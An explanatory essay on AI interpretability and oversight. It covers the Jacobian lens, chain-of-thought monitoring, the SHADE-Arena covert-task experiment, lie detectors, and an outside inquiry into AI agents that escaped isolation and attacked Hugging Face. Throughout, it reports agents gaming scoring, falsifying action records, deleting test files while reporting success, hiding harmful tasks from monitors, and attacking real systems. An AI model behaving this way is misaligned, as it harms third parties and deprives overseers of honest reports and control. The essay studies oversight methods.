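Steering and probes require researchers to choose a concept in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a tool without this requirement, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

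To build it, the researchers measured how small changes in a layer's activations affect the final layer, from which the model's next token follows directly. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts and over many positions in each. If *h* is the list of activations at one position *t* in a layer and *h*<sub>final</sub> is the list in the final layer at the same or a later position *t*′, the average is

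*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*t*</sub>

The lens multiplies the activations by *J*, rescales the result and applies the model's last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Suppose a layer had only two activations. Raising the first by one unit might raise the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, for an average of 2. Raising the second by one unit might add 0.5 on average. Activations of 4 and 2 would then give "spider" a score of 4 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 9, before rescaling. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context and leaves the words a model is generally disposed to output.

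The lens can show a step that the model never writes down. In an example from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, a Qwen model answers "eight" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens shows the unwritten word "spider" as an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues saw a model detect a bug in code it was reading and detect hidden instructions in some search results that were meant to hijack it. When they suppressed the parts of the activations that the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning, so the words the lens shows seem to reflect something the model uses.

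In safety tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens although the model's text expressed no such thoughts. So did "fake" and "fictional", which suggest that the model had recognised a test. When researchers removed those two concepts from the activations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously. This result is more worrying than the modest effects of steering on Mythos Preview, because the original tests had shown none of this behaviour. But the result comes from particular scenarios and does not show how often the model would act that way in real use.

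The lens handles only concepts that are single tokens, though extensions cover some phrases, and in roughly the first third of a model's layers the words are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary work on an improved version, the J++ lens, which leaves out positions that add noise to the average and filters out words that appear for no good reason. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that some working memory of this kind had to exist, because a model that solves a problem in several steps must store intermediate results between layers. The reviewer considers reading that memory very important, even if the memory lacks some of the properties that Gurnee and colleagues attribute to it.

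Gurnee and colleagues report that most of a model's features lie outside what the lens reads, and that the model does a great deal of automatic processing there. A harmful habit that needed no reasoning might never appear as a word in the lens's output.

The lens also produces too much text to read in full. It gives a ranked list of words for every layer at every token, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens from a model with 40 usable layers would produce 400,000 lists. Reading only the top ten words in each, at 250 words a minute, would take about 270 hours. Developers therefore have to search for words they already suspect are there or give the lists to another AI, which has the same problems as a delegated audit. The lens turns unlabelled numbers into words, but overseers still have to decide which words matter.

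### Written reasoning as another record

Most current models also write out their reasoning before answering or acting, in a chain of thought that people can easily read. This text is partly a real record of the model's steps, because each word becomes an input to everything the model computes afterwards. Anthropic found evidence of this by cutting off transcripts of Mythos Preview just before it did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and having it continue many times from that point. The model was less likely to do damage if it deliberated in writing first.

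But the record leaves out whatever the model computes between one word and the next. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the model's reasoning is "load-bearing" or justifies an answer it had already reached, which is one of the questions Steinhardt wants an oversight assistant to answer.

In an experiment called SHADE-Arena, researchers tell a model to do an ordinary task and secretly do a harmful one too, while another AI reads its reasoning and actions. When older Claude models had more room to think, they revealed the harmful task by discussing it in nearly every attempt. Mythos Preview mostly kept its written reasoning on the ordinary task. It completed the harmful one unnoticed in about 4–5% of attempts, compared with 0–3% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are low, and researchers had told it to be secretive, but it was evidently better than earlier models at doing one thing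 while writing about another.

Developers could also damage the record by accident. Suppose a developer wants to penalise shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or just by no longer mentioning them. For example, it might still take shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks but mention them in only 10, down from 30.

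A monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model openly admitted would record a large improvement, although the model took as many as before. To detect this, the developer would need a way to recognise shortcuts without relying on the model to mention them. An overseer who had only the model's reasoning could not notice the change, because the reasoning written after the error would look like that of a more honest model. How far anyone can treat the reasoning as an explanation therefore depends on how the model learned to write it, and the reasoning does not contain that information.

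The same problem could affect activations. If training penalized a model for activating a "deception" feature, the model might learn to deceive without activating it. When monitoring found problems in Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes corrected them in training, but it never used the features directly as a training signal.

The record may also be getting less informative even if developers make no mistakes in training. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet investigators may have little other evidence. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the reports on July's break-in at Hugging Face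 rely mainly on what the agents wrote, and that about 7% of the transcripts examined were partly falsified.

### How much developers trust their own checks

In April, Anthropic believed it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how Mythos Preview behaves in unusual situations, even though it had found signs of evaluation awareness in about 29% of the conversations in its main set of behavioural tests. By September, recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain, so in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gave examples of such actions by Claude.

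The company had to revise its estimate after these incidents, which shows that its pre-release checks had not prepared it for them. The checks were still useful, since they had caught similar behaviour in training, including attempts to get around restrictions. But the incidents show that a developer can find examples of a tendency without knowing where it will appear next.

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, published his account of the team's priorities on 3 December. The team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring for unspoken misalignment and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. He argues that these tools have become more urgent as models' written reasoning becomes less reliable.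 He also wants the tools to help developers anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Both teams have the access an overseer would want, and both have decided that partial methods are a better use of the next few years, though neither has shown that full understanding is impossible.

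Other people at Anthropic put more weight on what has already changed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could make sense of neural networks, and describes how researchers began to examine their internals. Anthropic writes that its plain-language tools make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. The findings about Mythos Preview support this modest claim.

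Outside reviewers are more sceptical of how developers turn such findings into decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's risk judgements "a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data without explaining what result would have changed its mind. He still tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. His criticism is fair. A developer could answer it by stating before the tests what finding would delay a release, but not by building better tools for reading activations.

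### The developers on the four questions

Developers can run any saved version of a model on any input, but they may study a different version from the one they release. Anthropic did its white-box work on early versions of Mythos Preview and warns that the final model may behave differently.

A model could misbehave so rarely that it never does so on the inputs its overseers run. Anthropic checked whether its models could do this by telling them to take a harmless action, such as giving a variable a certain name, in 1% of cases. A model that followed the instruction would take the action about 40 times in 4,000 runs. Mythos Preview never did, typically reasoning that 1% is low, so it should not act. When researchers suggested a way to generate random numbers, it took the action 18 times. The result is reassuring for now because the model is bad at acting at a set low rate, but training could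 improve this ability.

Changing the model's internal features sometimes had unexpected effects. Steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it more destructive, apparently because it deliberated less, and steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it more careful. In a session where the model searched a computer's memory for passwords, researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, and the search mostly stopped because the model refused to continue. Weakening the same feature also reduced the search, because the model no longer considered it. An overseer who relied on the feature's label would have expected only weakening it to reduce the search. Researchers also struggled to trace changes in behaviour during training to particular features, and sometimes did better by searching the training data for key phrases from the bad behaviour.

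Researchers searched for unsuspected tendencies mostly by starting from a list of concepts they had chosen, then adding features they came across while reading transcripts. The verbaliser doesn't need such a list. In one case, the model had been told to leave test files alone, but it deleted one that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. At about 10% of the tokens, the verbaliser described concern about being graded. The sparse autoencoder showed nothing specific to graders, so researchers using it alone would have had no sign of this concern. Anthropic thinks the autoencoder was probably too small to have learned a feature for graders.

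## The outside inquiry into the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. The researchers could read what the agents had written but could not run the model behind most of them, which is the reverse of the situation of Searle's man, who could run a program but could not read what it wrote.

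### Six days at OpenAI's offices

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent two days at OpenAI's offices in late July and returned twice in August, for six days in all. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

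OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

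OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It let the investigators quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They state that, apart from removals marked in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions.

About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The investigators could not prompt this model, so they could not experiment on it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not prompt it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible way to stop it from doing more damage. The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model used by the other 5% of the agents.

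### What the records showed

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. To check whether the transcripts were nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, though most transcripts had small gaps. Because both sets of records came from OpenAI, this check is more likely to catch accidental omissions than deliberate ones.

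According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal answers. Many of them had tasks that an unintended flaw in the test made impossible. They had found a way to produce the correct answers anyway, but a paper about the test led them to believe that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Someone who knew exactly how the test worked could not have deduced the agents' motive, because it depended on a false belief.

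The evidence for the motive is the agents' written reasoning. Some agents falsified records of their actions to fool the scoring program, but they showed no interest in altering their reasoning, which they seem to have assumed the program would not read. That is some reason to trust the reasoning. But the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

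The three investigators could not read so much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These AI analysts made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewing the case said the first might have made it sound too serious. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had joined the attack, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if their analysts had lied.

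### What rerunning the model could have tested

The records cover what each agent did on one occasion. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined the attack, but the records don't show what would have made an agent refuse.

One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined. With access to the prototype, the investigators could have tested this by restarting an agent just before it joined and replacing another agent's request with a neutral statement of the same information. If the agent joined in 90 of 100 replays with the request but only 40 of 100 with the neutral statement, the request would be a large part of the cause. The investigators could also have used replays to see whether agents still joined after learning that the scoring program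 did not read transcripts.

Experiments of this kind changed Anthropic's account of its own incidents. Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote that the internet they had reached was simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

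The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on a public site. Anthropic showed copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic then edited the transcript at a point just before the model committed to its plan and reran it. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model's excuse, that it believed the internet was not real, therefore made little difference to what it did, although it abandoned that course of action when a message stated outright that the target was real.

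Anthropic also tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and in none without a reminder. Another Claude model had called off its attack after realising that its target was real. That transcript would probably have reassured anyone who read it, but in most replays the model continued.

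An outside body can do similar work if it can run the model. The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the model in simulated versions of that test. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

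Rerunning has limits as evidence. Anthropic's edited transcripts did not perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and replays that start midway may continue bad behaviour already in the transcript. OpenAI's case would have been harder still to rerun, because hundreds of agents were responding to one another. Investigators could have replayed one agent with the other agents' messages held fixed, but as soon as it acted differently, they would have had to guess how the others would respond.

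### What further access would have added

Running the prototype would probably have helped METR's investigators most, and they could have done that without seeing its weights. Access to its activations might have helped less. When Anthropic applied its white-box tools to Mythos 5, the results "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic says it still trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than these tools.

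With training records, the investigators could have looked for the source of the behaviour, though they might not have found it. Anthropic had all its own training records but could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the bias on a separate test.

Some of the most useful additions to the inquiry would have required no access to the model. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report covers events before and after the attack, which METR's does not. With a longer period to examine and more time to do it, the outside investigators could have checked those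 events too.

### Exchanging access for data and computation

The inquiry's narrow terms partly motivated *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Debates about audits usually concern how much of a model an auditor may see. The study varies this access, the number of queries the auditor can make, and the amount of computation they can use, to find out whether more of one can make up for less of another.

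The study replaces the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit. The researchers vary the level of access *ℓ*, the number of queries *n* and, as a proxy for computation, the number of parameters in the probe *p*. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds the scores or probabilities behind the output, and further levels add hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. For each combination, the researchers record the probe's best score, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*), and draw curves through combinations with equal scores. If one curve includes both high access with few queries and low access with many, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries.

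The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access, such as seeing hidden layers, reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, because the gap depends only on the outputs. If about half the answers are yes, comparing 50 answers from each group typically gives an error of about 0.1, and comparing 5,000 from each gives about 0.01.

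In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose substitutes that reversed the model's decision but looked equally confident. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's decisions, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. The score behind the decision added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

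Access was therefore decisive in this task, but these gains raise the average only to about 0.69, which is too low to accuse a developer of cheating over a single response. An auditor who held the weights could instead run the model on the original query and compare the answers, without needing a probe, provided that the developer had handed over the same model it was using. The study omits this simplest test because its levels of access stop at hidden layers.

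### Lie detectors that read activations

The third task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. Researchers have often found that detectors can learn to recognise signs of falsehood or deception in a model's activations. Goyal and colleagues trained such detectors on four open models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the instructions were to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

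These are the average AUROC scores:

| What the detector could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Most of the gain from access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. On average, 100 transcripts with that layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 without it. Full access added 0.21 for the Mistral model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone.

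The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training. In some of the new lies, the model denied knowing something to a user who had stated a harmful aim. In others, it deliberately chose a different answer from its usual one under similar pressure, or claimed the opposite of its earlier description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the deliberately changed answers, the detectors for the Llama and Mistral models did no better than guessing, and they did slightly worse with access to hidden layers than with word probabilities alone.

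Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which is missing when a model lies for another reason. If so, training on more instructed lies would fit the detectors more closely to that effect. Consistent with this, training on more than about 560 transcripts improved scores on familiar lies but lowered them on new ones. An overseer who tested a detector only on instructed lies would think it nearly perfect.

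Even a detector that worked on every kind of lie might have missed Mythos 5's false claim that the internet was simulated. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest when it wrote this. If the model had convinced itself that the claim was true, its activations might not have marked the claim as false.

### Why developers limit access

The study of access, data and computation does not refute Casper and colleagues' 2024 argument that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. Its probes received activations but could not use gradients or retrain the model, and its auditors always knew what they were looking for.

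Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and private data. The worry is reasonable, since outsiders have extracted training data and copied some of a model's abilities with only ordinary black-box access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. In October the company therefore began giving a METR team employee-like access, so that the team could see confidential evidence and publish its conclusions.

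The auditor sees more under this arrangement, but the public may not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment of how well that evidence supports the conclusions, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

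An auditor who works by invitation also has a reason to be tactful. The investigators at OpenAI write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted the report and what they removed, though they stand by their findings. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to granting such a right. As adopted in 2024, its Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights, though "other technical means" might cover them. But the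 Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market, so the Commission probably could not have used this power to examine the prototype behind most of the July attack.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure and gives outside auditors no right to inspect a model. Developers must report "critical safety incidents". The law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger the reporting duty.

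Proposals in the US Congress go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. For now, American developers largely decide what outsiders may see, although several have pledged to work with independent evaluators.

### Whether a right to inspect weights would be enough

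Supporters of such a right are correct that it would let auditors make checks that black-box testing cannot replace. Auditors could confirm that a developer's reported answers came from the model, and could test a model's explanation of its own behaviour by changing the evidence and rerunning the model. These checks are important when a developer has an interest in the result.

A right to inspect weights would not have helped the July inquiry much on its own. The investigators would also have needed somewhere secure to run the prototype, the agents' transcripts, more time, and permission to ask why the behaviour arose. Just reading the transcripts used about $400,000 of computation. A law for such cases should require developers to keep a model available to investigators after a serious incident, even if they shut it down for every other purpose. It should also specify in advance what auditors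 may publish.

The results of the lie detectors and the auditing games depend heavily on whether auditors have practised on the right kind of failure. They are therefore weak evidence that inspection could certify a model as safe, as some supporters hope.

### The inquiry on the four questions

METR's investigators could only look up what the prototype had done on the inputs it had received, and could not find out what it would do on inputs they chose.

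The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded most questions about how the agents would behave on other inputs, including whether they would have caused more serious harm elsewhere. Anthropic could estimate this for its own models by building new tests that resembled its incidents. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the test was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do to real targets.

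The records support the view that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the message board drew them into the attack. Without reruns, nobody outside OpenAI could measure how much either factor contributed or test a remedy.

Neither company found the tendency before it caused harm. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. After the incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, but by then it knew what to look for. It also tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.
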